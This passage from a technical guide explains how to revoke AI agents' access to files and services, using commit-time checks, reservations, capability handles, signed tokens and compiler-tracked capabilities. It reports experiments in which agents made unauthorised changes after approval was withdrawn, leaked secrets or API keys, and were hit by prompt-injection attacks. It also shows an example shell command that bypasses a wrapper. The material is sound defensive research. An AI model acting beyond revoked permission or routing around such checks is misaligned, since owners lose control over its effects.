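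*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which all the usual signs that an agent has been stopped are misleading. The agent places a message in a queue on another service and reserves a resource there. Its owner then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the agent's process has exited. But the message is still in the queue, so a worker on the other service can pick it up and use the reservation.

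In their remedy, the owner first records that the grant is over, which stops anyone from issuing new access under it. Each service that could apply an effect then installs a "fence", after which it rejects anything that depends on the old grant. In their scripted tests, two runs that relied on cancellation alone accepted a late effect, as did one that ended the grant without installing a fence. Both runs that ended the grant and installed a fence rejected it. The tests are few, but the difference has a clear explanation, because only the service that applies an effect can refuse it at the last moment.

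### Checking authority at the commit point

The commit point is the last moment when a system can withhold an effect. For a payment, it is when the bank records the transfer, and for Alice's report, it is when the file becomes visible to readers. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which services check authority at this moment, in the same indivisible operation that applies the effect.

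The service needs what he calls a complete justification, which has up to five parts:

| Part | What it establishes | Example for Alice's report |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Alice has approved publication and not withdrawn it |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The text is the text Alice approved |
| Dependencies | Any required earlier steps are complete | The figures check has passed |
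| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The request is to publish this report, not the budget |
| Eligibility | The route the request took is still open | Alice has not cancelled the agent's session |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding. The service's policy determines whether it also needs the other three.

Different systems often hold these facts. An approval service records what Alice has approved, a file server tracks versions, and the program that runs the agent records whether its session is live. Each system's own check can correctly pass even when the effect as a whole has no valid approval.

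### Combining two half-valid approvals

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket. A manager gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket when it is at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but approval 3 is still live:

| | Is the approval live? | Does it match the ticket's current version? |
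|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it covers version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it covers version 8 |

A carelessly designed service checks the approval and the version separately. It finds a live approval (number 3) and a statement that matches the current version (from number 4), so it makes the change. Both statements are authentic, but no live approval covers the ticket's current version.

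The service should check that every part holds in the same justification, but the careless service checks only that each part holds in some justification. To allow the stricter check, each statement carries the identifier of its justification, and the service accepts only a full set of statements with the same identifier. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, with this check, if the policy requires a premise, every justification the service accepts contains a live approval given for the current version. The proof assumes that the systems issuing the statements are honest and never reuse an identifier. The careless service's mistake appears only in cases he constructed, so it's unclear how often real services make it.

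The same rule means that an outdated approval does not cancel a valid one. If Alice and a colleague have both approved the current text and Alice withdraws her approval, the colleague's approval still allows the agent to publish. Alice therefore has to know who else can approve publication before she relies on withdrawing her approval to stop it.

### Publishing the report in one transaction

Suppose Alice's approvals and reports are in the same database, represented here by `db`. A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all:

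```js
function publish(approvalId) {
  return db.transaction(() => {
    const approval = db.getApproval(approvalId);
    const report = db.getReport(approval.reportId);
    if (approval.revoked || approval.used)
      throw new Error("no live approval");
    if (!(Date.now() < approval.end))
      throw new Error("approval expired");
    if (fingerprint(report.text) !== approval.fingerprint)
      throw new Error("text has changed");
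    db.markUsed(approval);
    db.release(report);
  });
}

function revokeApproval(approvalId) {
  return db.transaction(() => {
    const approval = db.getApproval(approvalId);
    db.markRevoked(approval);
    return approval.used ? "already published" : "stopped";
  });
}
```

Alice sets the database to its strictest isolation level, which makes simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after the other. If she revokes the approval first, `publish` finds the revocation and stops. If `publish` gets there first, the report goes out and `revokeApproval` tells her that she was too late. Either way, she knows which happened. (CapLease also settles this by order, since revocation cancels a transfer only before a program has claimed it.)

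The agent supplies only the approval's identifier, and the function looks up the report from the approval, so the agent can't use an approval for one report to publish another. Alice would add the figures check and the state of the agent's session as more conditions inside the transaction. The protection also depends on `publish` being the only way to release a report, because an agent that could call `file.publish()` directly would bypass the checks.

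Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, first checks for a complete justification and then passes the request to the service, which checks again as it applies the effect. The early check gives a clear reason for a refusal, such as a missing approval, but only the service's check prevents the race. In his tests, a service that performed the whole check itself was just as safe without CommitGate.

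### When approval and report belong to different services

Alice may keep her approvals on one server and publish through a web host run by someone else, so no single transaction covers both. The host could check with the approval server that the approval is still valid, but Alice might revoke it between the check and the publication. This is the same race that the caretaker has, but across two separate systems.

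Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation. The approval server checks the approval and issues a signed, single-use permit that names the exact effect, the version of the report and an expiry time. The host then checks the permit, marks it as used and publishes the report in one operation, without needing to contact the approval server again.

He compared this with weaker checks on a ticket system in which one service held the approvals and another held the tickets. Every case ran 15 times, always with the same result:

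| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket version only | Change made | Change made |
| Both services, by the client | Refused | Change made |
| Both services, again just before the write | Refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Checking the ticket's version didn't help because withdrawing an approval leaves the ticket unchanged. Checking both services caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but even a late check left a gap before the write in which an approval could be withdrawn. All five arrangements allowed changes when the approval was valid. The outcomes follow from the design of each check, so the table shows how the race happens but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

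A reservation has its own gap. Once the approval server has issued it, the host will accept it until it expires, even if Alice withdraws her approval in the meantime. If a reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each server's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the host may use it up to

*τ* + 2*ε*

seconds after its issue. With a reservation of 300 milliseconds and clocks accurate to one millisecond, that is 302 milliseconds. In the comparison above, the approvals always disappeared before the approval server had issued a reservation, so those tests did not exercise this gap. Santos-Grueiro did reproduce it in a separate test with a simulated clock. To close it completely, the approval server would need a way to revoke reservations, or the two services would have to coordinate each write.

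Shorter reservations reduce the gap but may expire before the host can use them. With 16 simultaneous workers sharing one client program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to pass the permit on. When each worker had its own program and changed a different item, at least 95% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. When all 16 tried to change the same item, only one succeeded, because its write created a new version that the other permits did not cover.

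CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, compared with a simpler authoriser that also issued reservations. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate's extra work took less than one millisecond of that on average. These figures don't show how much time reservations themselves add, because both systems used them. Even 57 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to propose an action.

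### How approvals fail in agent products

Santos-Grueiro's study covers 17 security flaws in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw. Five of them match this race, because an approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. In one, OpenClaw queued an approved action and carried it out after the owner had tightened the policy. In another, someone redirected a link after the user had approved a working directory, so the command ran in a different directory.

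In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed; the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. Claude Code let users approve a plugin at a fixed version but could then install a different version from a branch with the same name. OpenClaw accepted an approval for a command on one machine as permission to run it on another. Comparing the exact action with the approval would have helped in these cases, but faster revocation would not have.

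Both types of flaw occur in products people use. We can't estimate from this sample how common such problems are or which type is more frequent in general, because 13 of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro selected only flaws that involved an approval.

Common toolkits have the same gap. After a person approves a pending action, LangChain and OpenHands (a toolkit for coding agents) run it without checking whether the approval is still valid. The approval may be minutes or hours old by then if the agent was waiting for another step.

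### Whether agents notice that their approval has gone

A well-behaved agent might stop by itself when it loses permission. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing records on a service. Their instructions said to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorised change, on a service that did not check authority itself:

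| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's cybersecurity filter refused the rest.

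The first column makes the agents look worse than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have discovered it by rereading the record. Four of the models still made between 8 and 13 unauthorised changes each in those runs, and Fable made 6 in the 11 runs its provider allowed.

The notices worked well for the three commercial models but less well for Qwen, mainly because it often sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT a great deal, Sonnet somewhat and the other models little. GPT checked its status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Alice should therefore have her program tell the agent when she revokes access, which also keeps it from making calls that will fail. She can't rely on the notice for security,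 because she may revoke access after the agent has read its last message.

In 23 LangChain test runs, the agent requested a change, a person approved it, and circumstances changed before LangChain carried it out. LangChain made all 28 unauthorised changes in these runs. In matching runs with commit-time checks, the service's adapter refused all 28. Better models would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly obedient one would have had no chance to act between the change in circumstances and the execution.

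Task scores can hide such failures. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew approval during three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models still completed every task, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full credit despite the unauthorised changes because it compares only the final state of the database.

### What agents do after a refusal

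A refusal at the last moment could cause an agent to give up or look for a way around it. In the OpenHands experiments, agents fixed a bug, ran the tests and published the result to a live version of the software. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish there. The agents had separate permission to publish to a staging area, a private copy used for trials, and were instructed to use it if they lost permission for the live version.

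GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did this four times. All 12 attempts reached the live version without permission when the service checked only that the files were consistent, and none did when it also checked the approval. After the refusal, the agents published to the staging area in 11 runs and stopped in one. None had checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. The code passed its tests in every case, so checking its quality would not have caught the unauthorised publications.

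These models handled refusals well, but their instructions had specified what to do after one. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even when nobody withdrew permission, so their runs provide little evidence either way. Alice could do the same by letting the agent save a draft whenever `publish` fails and telling it in advance that it can. She should give it separate permission for drafts, so that saving one does not depend on the approval she has just withdrawn.

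Commit-time checks can also refuse harmless actions. In the LangChain tests, each approval covered one version of the whole ticket, so an edit to an irrelevant field invalidated it. All five models sometimes requested two changes at once under approvals for the same version, so the first change invalidated the approval for the second. Alice's fingerprint should therefore cover the text readers will see, but not the file's comments or the time someone last opened it. If the agent must publish two related files, she should approve them as one action.

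### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation cannot stop an effect that has passed its commit point. Neither Santos-Grueiro's system nor Zhu and Wang's covers such effects in its guarantees. Alice can take the report down, but that is a new action with its own result, and readers may already have saved or forwarded the report. A bank may return a payment if the recipient cooperates, but nobody can unsend an email.

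For some actions, Alice can move the commit point later. Suppose `publish` puts the report in a queue and a separate program releases it ten minutes later, running the full check at the moment of release. This delays publication but gives Alice ten minutes to read the final text and withdraw her approval. If the program ran the check only when the report entered the queue, withdrawing approval during the delay would not stop publication.

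Information that the agent has already read is also beyond recall. For a read, the commit point comes when the text leaves Alice's program, so a slow read needs another check after the file responds:

```js
const text = await file.read();
if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
return text;
```

If Alice revokes access while the file is loading, the agent gets an error instead of the text. The same code would be misleading around `write`, because the file would already have changed by the second check, and the agent could take the error to mean that it hadn't. After a write, the caretaker should report the actual result, even if the grant has ended.

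A request can disclose information even if it looks read-only. If the agent searches the web for a phrase from the payroll, the search company receives that phrase, and withholding the results from the agent would not undo the disclosure. The check therefore has to happen before the request leaves Alice's system.

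## Placing the wrapper between the model and its tools

So far, the agent's runtime has called Alice's caretakers and membranes directly, as objects in the same program. Real agents often run as separate programs on other machines, and a model can only produce text. Alice therefore needs something to represent a file on the agent's side while the file and the check stay on hers. The agent can write programs that call her objects through stubs, it can include handles in ordinary tool calls, or its runtime can present a signed token to a gateway.

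### Live objects in a sandbox

Some agents write a short program instead of requesting one tool call at a time. The program can call several tools, filter the results and pass only the useful part to the model. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that turning a tool server into a programming interface can cut an agent's token use by 81%.

Such a program has to run where it can reach only the objects Alice chooses. Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers let a parent program start another program from text and run it in a separate isolate, an instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds, so the parent can create one for each task and then discard it. Varda and colleagues point out that developers are tempted to reuse slower sandboxes for several tasks, which weakens security. They concede that V8 has more security bugs than typical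 virtual-machine software, which is why Cloudflare adds further layers of protection.

The parent decides which references the sandbox gets. For example, Cloudflare describes a parent that gives a program a storage object limited to one customer's entries. In *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, Varda (2025) calls the parent a supervisor and finds this approach "so much easier than trying to filter traffic". A traffic filter has to interpret every header and parameter of someone else's interface, whereas a wrapper contains only the functions its author wrote.

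The sandbox calls the parent's objects in the same way as Cap'n Web, an open-source library for calling objects over a network. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) explains the mechanism, which looks like this for Alice's folder:

1. Each side of a connection keeps a table of the objects it has exposed to the other side.
2. When Alice's program sends the folder, the library adds it to her table under a number, such as −1, and sends only the number.
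3. The agent's side receives a stub, an object that turns each method call into a message containing that number.
4. When the agent calls `open("report")` on the stub, Alice's program looks up −1 and calls `open` on the folder. The result is another object, so it gets its own number and the agent gets a second stub.

These numbers are easy to guess, but guessing doesn't help the agent because each number works only on its own connection, and the table contains only what Alice's program has exposed there.

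Alice can build her membrane into the objects she sends:

```js
function makeGrant(minutes) {
  let end = Date.now() + minutes * 60000;
  return {
    check()  { if (!(Date.now() < end)) throw new Error("grant ended"); },
    revoke() { end = 0; }
  };
}

class GrantedFile extends RpcTarget {
  #file; #grant;
  constructor(file, grant) {
    super(); this.#file = file; this.#grant = grant;
  }
  read() {
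    this.#grant.check();
    return this.#file.read();
  }
  write(text) {
    this.#grant.check();
    if (typeof text !== "string") throw new Error("not text");
    this.#file.write(text);
  }
}

class GrantedFolder extends RpcTarget {
  #folder; #grant;
  constructor(folder, grant) {
    super(); this.#folder = folder; this.#grant = grant;
  }
  open(name) {
    this.#grant.check();
    return new GrantedFile(this.#folder.open(name), this.#grant);
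  }
}

const grant = makeGrant(30);
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-03-01",
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": agentCode },    // the model's program
  env: {},
  globalOutbound: null                   // no network access
});
await worker.getEntrypoint().run(new GrantedFolder(folder, grant));
```

`RpcTarget` marks a class whose objects stay in Alice's program and are passed to the agent as stubs. Every file the agent gets from the folder shares the folder's grant, so one call to `grant.revoke()` cuts off access to all of them. The checks run in Alice's program, where the files are, so they also stop calls that the agent sent before the revocation but the program has not yet started. The sandbox has its own built-in functions, so the agent's code cannot tamper with the ones that Alice's wrappers use.

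Two details in the code come from warnings in the documentation for Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* library. The agent can call any method of the class, including those marked `private` in TypeScript, because that marking disappears before the program runs. Names that begin with `#` stay private. The library also doesn't check the types of arguments. Without the check in `write`, the agent could send a function instead of text, and the file would receive a stub leading back to the agent.

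### Disposing of a stub does not revoke access

Stubs have a dispose operation that Alice could mistake for a gate. Cloudflare's *Lifecycle* explains that it exists to free memory. JavaScript normally discards an object once nothing refers to it, but it can't detect references held on the other side of a connection. The program holding the stub therefore has to call dispose when it has finished, and an agent can keep its access by not doing so.

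When a sandboxed program receives a stub as an argument, the system automatically disposes of that stub at the end of the call. This isn't a reliable expiry, because the program can first call `dup()` to make a duplicate that stays valid after the original is gone. The target can have code that runs on disposal, but only after the holder has disposed of every duplicate.

Closing the connection ends access because every stub on it then fails. In Cap'n Web's batch mode, where the client sends a group of calls in one web request, this happens as soon as the batch is complete. But closing a connection also ends every other grant on it, and an agent with a login key can reconnect and get new stubs.

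Alice also can't assume that closing her connection will always cut off programs to which she passed someone else's object. Cloudflare notes that calls to such an object currently go through the program that passed it, but that a later version may let the two ends connect directly. With `grant.check()` in the wrapper, her revocation works either way.

### Handles in ordinary tool calls

An agent that requests one tool call at a time has no stubs, because everything it sends and receives is text. The tool server can give it handles instead. Suppose that Alice's files are in a storage system that identifies each of them by a fixed string, such as `file-482`. Her server never shows these strings to the agent:

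```js
const handles = new Map();    // handle -> { id, grant }

function wrap(id, grant) {
  const handle = crypto.randomUUID();
  handles.set(handle, { id, grant });
  return handle;
}

function unwrap(handle, session) {
  const entry = handles.get(handle);
  if (!entry || entry.grant.session !== session)
    throw new Error("unknown handle");
  if (!entry.grant.live || !(Date.now() < entry.grant.end))
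    throw new Error("grant ended");
  return entry;
}

const tools = {
  list(session, handle) {
    const { id, grant } = unwrap(handle, session);
    return storage.list(id).map(file =>
      ({ name: file.name, handle: wrap(file.id, grant) }));
  },
  read(session, handle) {
    return storage.read(unwrap(handle, session).id);
  },
  write(session, handle, text) {
    storage.write(unwrap(handle, session).id, text);
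  }
};
```

At 10:00 Alice's program creates a grant and gives the agent one handle, for the folder. The agent calls `list` with that handle and receives the name of each file and a new handle for it. The agent then calls `write` with the report's handle and some text. At 10:12 Alice sets `grant.live` to false, and after that the server refuses the folder's handle and every handle that came from it.

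This is a membrane like the JavaScript version, but it handles text instead of objects. The server wraps each identifier on the way out and unwraps each handle on the way in. Two calls to `list` produce two different handles for the report, so the server needs the same second table if the agent has to recognise a file it has seen before.

A tool server can't distinguish identifiers from other text the way a JavaScript membrane distinguishes objects from text, so the programmer has to know which parts of each result are identifiers. `list` therefore returns only the file's name and its new handle. If it copied the storage system's whole response and replaced only the file's identifier, the agent might also receive the parent folder's identifier or a download link that works without the server. An identifier inside a file's text does less harm, because these tools accept only handles.

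The model's output contains handles, which can end up in logs and emails, so the server checks that each handle belongs to the session using it. It must identify the session from the connection, not from an argument that the model fills in. If the server crashes and loses its table, all the handles stop working, which is inconvenient but safe. If it saves the table to disk, it should save each grant's state in the same record, or a restart could revive a grant that Alice had closed.

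PORTICO, the system for ending grants when their reason ends, works in this way. Santos-Grueiro provides it as a Model Context Protocol server named `portico-tool`, so compatible coding agents can connect to it. The server has operations for requesting access, for using files and running tests through handles, and for closing a grant. In his example of a change to two source files, one grant produces two handles:

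| Handle | File | Access |
|---|---|---|
| `g0001:r1` | `src/serialization.py` | Read and write |
| `g0001:r2` | `tests/test_serialization.py` | Read only |

Each handle has its own permissions, so a single grant can let an agent change one file and only read another. Closing the grant voids both handles. Alice's JavaScript membrane needed a separate caretaker to vary permissions this way.

PORTICO creates handles only for files that its contract names, which suits a large project where most files are irrelevant to the task. Alice's version creates handles for whatever it lists, so it suits a folder that the agent has to explore.

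Many existing tools expect a path rather than a handle. PORTICO can accept a path to a file if the agent already has a live handle for that file. Otherwise it refuses the call or treats it as a request for access.

### AgentCap: a signed token for each call

A handle is useful only to a server that can read the table behind it. A signed token carries the terms of the grant with it, so any server that knows the issuer's public key can check them. In AgentCap, a gateway does this in front of the tools. If Alice's agent wants to change the report, the call goes through these steps:

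1. The model proposes the call and declares an intent, such as updating the report.
2. The runtime's tool interface sends the proposal to a policy engine, a program with no language model in it.
3. The policy engine checks the request and, if it passes, signs a token. The token states the agent, session, action, resource, intent, expiry time and number of calls.
4. The runtime presents the token to the gateway with the call.
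5. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining calls and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also checks that the call comes from the right agent and matches the action and resource in the token.

The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The tool must be in its catalogue, the intent must be on the list for that tool, and sensitive arguments must have support from a trusted source. The agent must not be in quarantine, must have a high enough trust score, and must already hold tokens for any required earlier steps. The new token must also not create a forbidden combination with others from the same session. This last rule could stop an agent from having access to payroll and email at the same time.

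Such rules can conflict. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks a policy for problems before anyone uses it. In their customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required a token that another ruled out.

Tokens are short-lived and narrow. The sample banking policy allows one payment per token, and the token expires after 30 seconds. A token for the report doesn't cover other files, so an agent that finds the budget in the folder has to ask for another token. Alice could issue a token for the whole folder, but then the gateway has to work out which files a name or path actually refers to.

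Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models, now old, on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions:

| Model and benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
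| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

The protection also reduced task completion by 3 to 12 percentage points when there was no attack. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to produce a misleading answer, which checking tool calls cannot prevent. Others used arguments or fields that the policy had left unprotected.

Suresh and Gao ran each test once, so small differences mean little. They also wrote the policies by hand from the benchmarks' tools and tasks before running the attacks, so the results show what AgentCap can do when someone knows in advance what the agent will have to do. This also affects their comparison with Progent, a system in which a model, rather than a person, writes the policy during the run. Progent completed 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 74.9%.

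AgentCap can revoke tokens without waiting for Alice. Each agent's trust score starts at 0.8. A refused or suspicious call multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal call moves it 1% of the way towards 1. After two bad calls in a row the agent loses its write access, and after three it loses all access.

An honest agent can trigger this too. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. One refused call lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal calls before it can pay anyone. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, and AgentCap never blocked a legitimate request, but each trial contained only one such request, so the tests provide little evidence about this problem.

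### Macaroons: tokens that a holder can narrow

Suresh and Gao build on earlier work on tokens that can become narrower but not broader. Their example is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014. A server creates a macaroon with a secret key *k*, and anyone who holds one can add conditions to it. Each condition changes the signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "file = report")

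*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time < 10:30")

HMAC mixes a key with a message in a way that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Suppose Alice has a macaroon for the whole folder, with the signature *s*₀. She adds the two conditions without contacting the server, and gives the agent the identifier, the conditions and *s*₂. To remove the time limit, the agent would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. It could still add a third condition.

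When the agent uses the macaroon, the server repeats the calculation from *k*, compares the result with the agent's signature and checks each condition. Anyone who can check a macaroon this way can also create one, because both need *k*. AgentCap uses public-key signatures instead, so its gateway can check tokens without being able to create them.

Adding a condition to a macaroon creates a narrower copy and leaves earlier copies unchanged. If Alice gives the agent a macaroon that is valid until 10:30 and changes her mind at 10:12, she can't make the agent's copy expire sooner.

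### Checking a token offline or looking it up

A signature proves what the issuer agreed to when it signed the token. It can't show what has happened since. If Alice revokes access at 10:12, the time of the last call that a gateway might accept depends on what else it checks:

| What the gateway checks | Last call it might accept |
|---|---|
| Signature and expiry of a 30-minute token | 10:30 |
| Signature and expiry of 30-second tokens, which the issuer stops renewing at 10:12 | 10:12:30 |
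| A copy of the revocation list, updated every five seconds | 10:12:05 |
| The revocation list itself, on every call | 10:12 |

A call already in progress may still take effect later, unless the service checks again at the commit point.

A limit on the number of calls needs a lookup for the same reason. The token can include a limit of one payment, but only a shared record shows whether someone has already made that payment. AgentCap's gateway therefore combines the signed terms with its own current records. Creating a token took Suresh and Gao's system a median of 67 microseconds, and checking one took 80. A lookup on another server would take much longer.

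Looking up every token also makes the gateway depend on the revocation list. If it can't reach the list, it has to refuse the call, so an outage there stops all the agents. Very short-lived tokens move this dependency to the issuer. Alice might check tokens offline for reading harmless files and accept that a revocation takes 30 seconds to work, but she needs the lookup for `publish`.

Tokens can also leak, and a plain token works for anyone who copies it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends binding each token to a key that the runtime holds and the model never receives. DPoP, an existing web standard, does this by requiring a fresh proof with every request. The proof covers the request's method and address but not its contents, so the runtime should finalize the whole request before asking for approval and then send exactly that request. Otherwise, the text sent could differ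 from the text approved.

### Tracked capabilities in Scala

In the placements above, the wrapper checks a call when it happens. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks much of the agent's program before it runs. The agent writes code in Scala 3, whose compiler can record in a value's type which capabilities the value uses. It submits pieces of code to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol, and TACIT runs only those that compile.

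To update the report, the agent opens a block that gives it temporary access to the folder:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/home/alice/reports"): fs =>
  fs.access("report.txt").write("Sales rose 4%")
```

The capability `fs` stops working when the block ends. The agent might try to keep it by returning a function that uses it later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/home/alice/reports"): fs =>
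  () => fs.access("report.txt").read()
later()
```

The compiler rejects this because the function's type includes `fs`, and the type of the block's result can't refer to `fs`. The same rule blocks attempts to hide the capability in a list or an outside variable. TACIT also turns off language features that would let code escape these checks, such as unchecked type conversions. Some checks still happen at runtime, including the one that keeps paths inside the permitted folder.

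TACIT can also protect text the agent has already read, which a membrane can't revoke. It puts the contents of secret files in a container called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents only with functions that use no capabilities, so those functions can't write to a file or send anything over the network. If the agent prints the container, the user sees the text but the model receives only asterisks. The agent can have a separate, trusted model summarise a secret report, and the summary stays in the container.

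Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project containing API keys and confidential documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each went through 131 trials with the container and 131 without it. With the container, no secret reached either agent's output, and Sonnet completed 99% of its tasks and MiniMax 90%. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11.

Most of those failures came from users who asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be administrators. Without the container, injected instructions succeeded only three times in 240 trials, so this test could show little improvement against them. In a separate test on four sets of AgentDojo tasks, TACIT blocked every injection but one.

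Writing in Scala hardly affected the agents' ordinary work. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with normal tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7% instead of 43.3%. At most 8% of the customer-service programs needed another attempt after a compiler error.

The type check runs before the program starts, so it can't help Alice revoke access early when she notices something at 10:12. If the agent's block contains a loop of a thousand writes, the types allow all of them. Access does end with the block, so it doesn't linger between steps, which makes short blocks a good default. To stop a block halfway, Alice would still need a check on every write, which she could add by building her caretaker into the library that supplies `fs`.

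Types also can't rule out every leak. A program could reveal one bit of a secret by running for a longer or shorter time depending on that bit. And the compiler's guarantees don't cover outside programs that the agent starts, such as a build tool.

### Second routes to the target

All of these designs fail if the agent can reach the file without going through the wrapper. Suppose Alice gives her agent a handle for the report and also a command shell that runs under her account. After she closes the grant, the agent can still run this:

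```
echo "Sales fell 9%" > ~/reports/report.txt
```

The server rejects the old handle, but the shell doesn't go through the server. Suresh and Gao's guarantees assume that an attacker can't bypass the gateway, and Santos-Grueiro's exclude any shell, network or file access that PORTICO doesn't control. These limits are reasonable for the systems, but they mean Alice has to close the other routes herself.

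A shell should run under an account, or in a container, that can't open the folder. PORTICO can also control individual commands by working out which files and network addresses each one would use and checking them against the live grants. If it can't classify a command, it refuses the command or asks a person.

An agent can also bypass the wrapper through the network. Cloudflare observes that controlling every tool call achieves nothing if the agent can open its own connection to any address. A Dynamic Worker allows this if the parent leaves out `globalOutbound`, because the sandbox then inherits the parent's network access, which Cloudflare says usually means the whole internet. Alice's code prevents this by setting `globalOutbound` to `null`. Cloudflare recommends enforcing limits both in the runtime and on the network, so that a fault in one doesn't open the other.

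Stray credentials are harder to find. Long-lived keys remain in logs, memory and environment variables after the work that needed them ends, and coding agents often receive a whole project directory that contains keys. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed that Claude 4.5 Haiku could copy a configuration file containing a private API key into a new project and then publish the project on GitHub. Anyone who found that key could use the service behind it, even if the agent's grant had expired or been revoked.

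It is better if the agent never has the key. In a Dynamic Worker, the parent can intercept each web request from the sandbox and add the key before forwarding it. The agent can then use the service but can't copy the key or use it elsewhere. The parent still has to check that the grant is valid before adding the key, or the agent will keep access after the grant ends.

The tool's own code can also be a second route, because a wrapper controls the calls that go into the tool but not what the tool does with them. Adam and colleagues give the example of a file-writing tool that also reports the size of each write to a metrics service, though its description doesn't mention this. They propose analysing a tool's code to list everything it can do to files and networks. The user's program would refuse any tool whose effects break the user's policy. For effects that are sometimes acceptable, such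 as writing a file, the tool's developer would add a small sandbox that checks the actual path during each call.

They have tried a prototype on one real tool server, and it found effects that no sandbox covered. For tools on someone else's server, their design also needs proof that the server is running the code they analysed. Without that proof, Alice has to treat anything she sends to the tool as disclosed to whoever runs it.

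## Passing grants to other agents and keeping a record

Suppose Alice's agent splits the work on the report among three helpers. A checker compares the figures, a drafter writes the text and a proofreader reads the result. The agent can give each helper its own caretaker, wrapped around the one that Alice gave the agent:

```js
// Alice's program, at 10:00:
const root = makeTimedCaretaker(file, ["read", "write"], 30, 30);
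agent.start(root.caretaker);

// The agent's runtime, also at 10:00.
// "report" is the caretaker it received from Alice:
const checker     = makeTimedCaretaker(report, ["read"], 10, 10);
const drafter     = makeTimedCaretaker(report, ["read", "write"], 20, 20);
const proofreader = makeTimedCaretaker(report, ["read", "publish"], 60, 60);

// The drafter's runtime, at 10:10.
// "draft" is the caretaker it received from the agent:
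const charts = makeTimedCaretaker(draft, ["read"], 15, 15);
```

An agent delegates when it passes some or all of its granted access to another agent. Delegation needs no new mechanism, because a caretaker can wrap another caretaker just as it wraps a file. In the last line, the drafter delegates again, to a fourth helper that draws charts. When the chart helper calls `read`, the call goes through its own caretaker, then the drafter's, then the agent's before it reaches the file.

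### Who loses access

Whoever makes a caretaker keeps its gate. Alice has the gate for the whole tree, the agent has one for each of its three helpers, and the drafter has one for the chart helper:

| Gate used | Who loses access | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's, for the agent | The agent and all four helpers | Alice's program |
| The agent's, for the drafter | The drafter and the chart helper | The agent, the checker and the proofreader |
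| The drafter's, for the chart helper | The chart helper | Everyone else |

If the agent had passed its own caretaker to every helper, the only gate would be Alice's, and closing it would cut everyone off. Karger (1988), in *Improving Security and Performance for Capability Systems*, makes the same point about Redell's original design, in which an owner needs a separate revoker for each user. He also describes a chain in which one of those users passes access to a third person, whom the owner can cut off without knowing that they exist.

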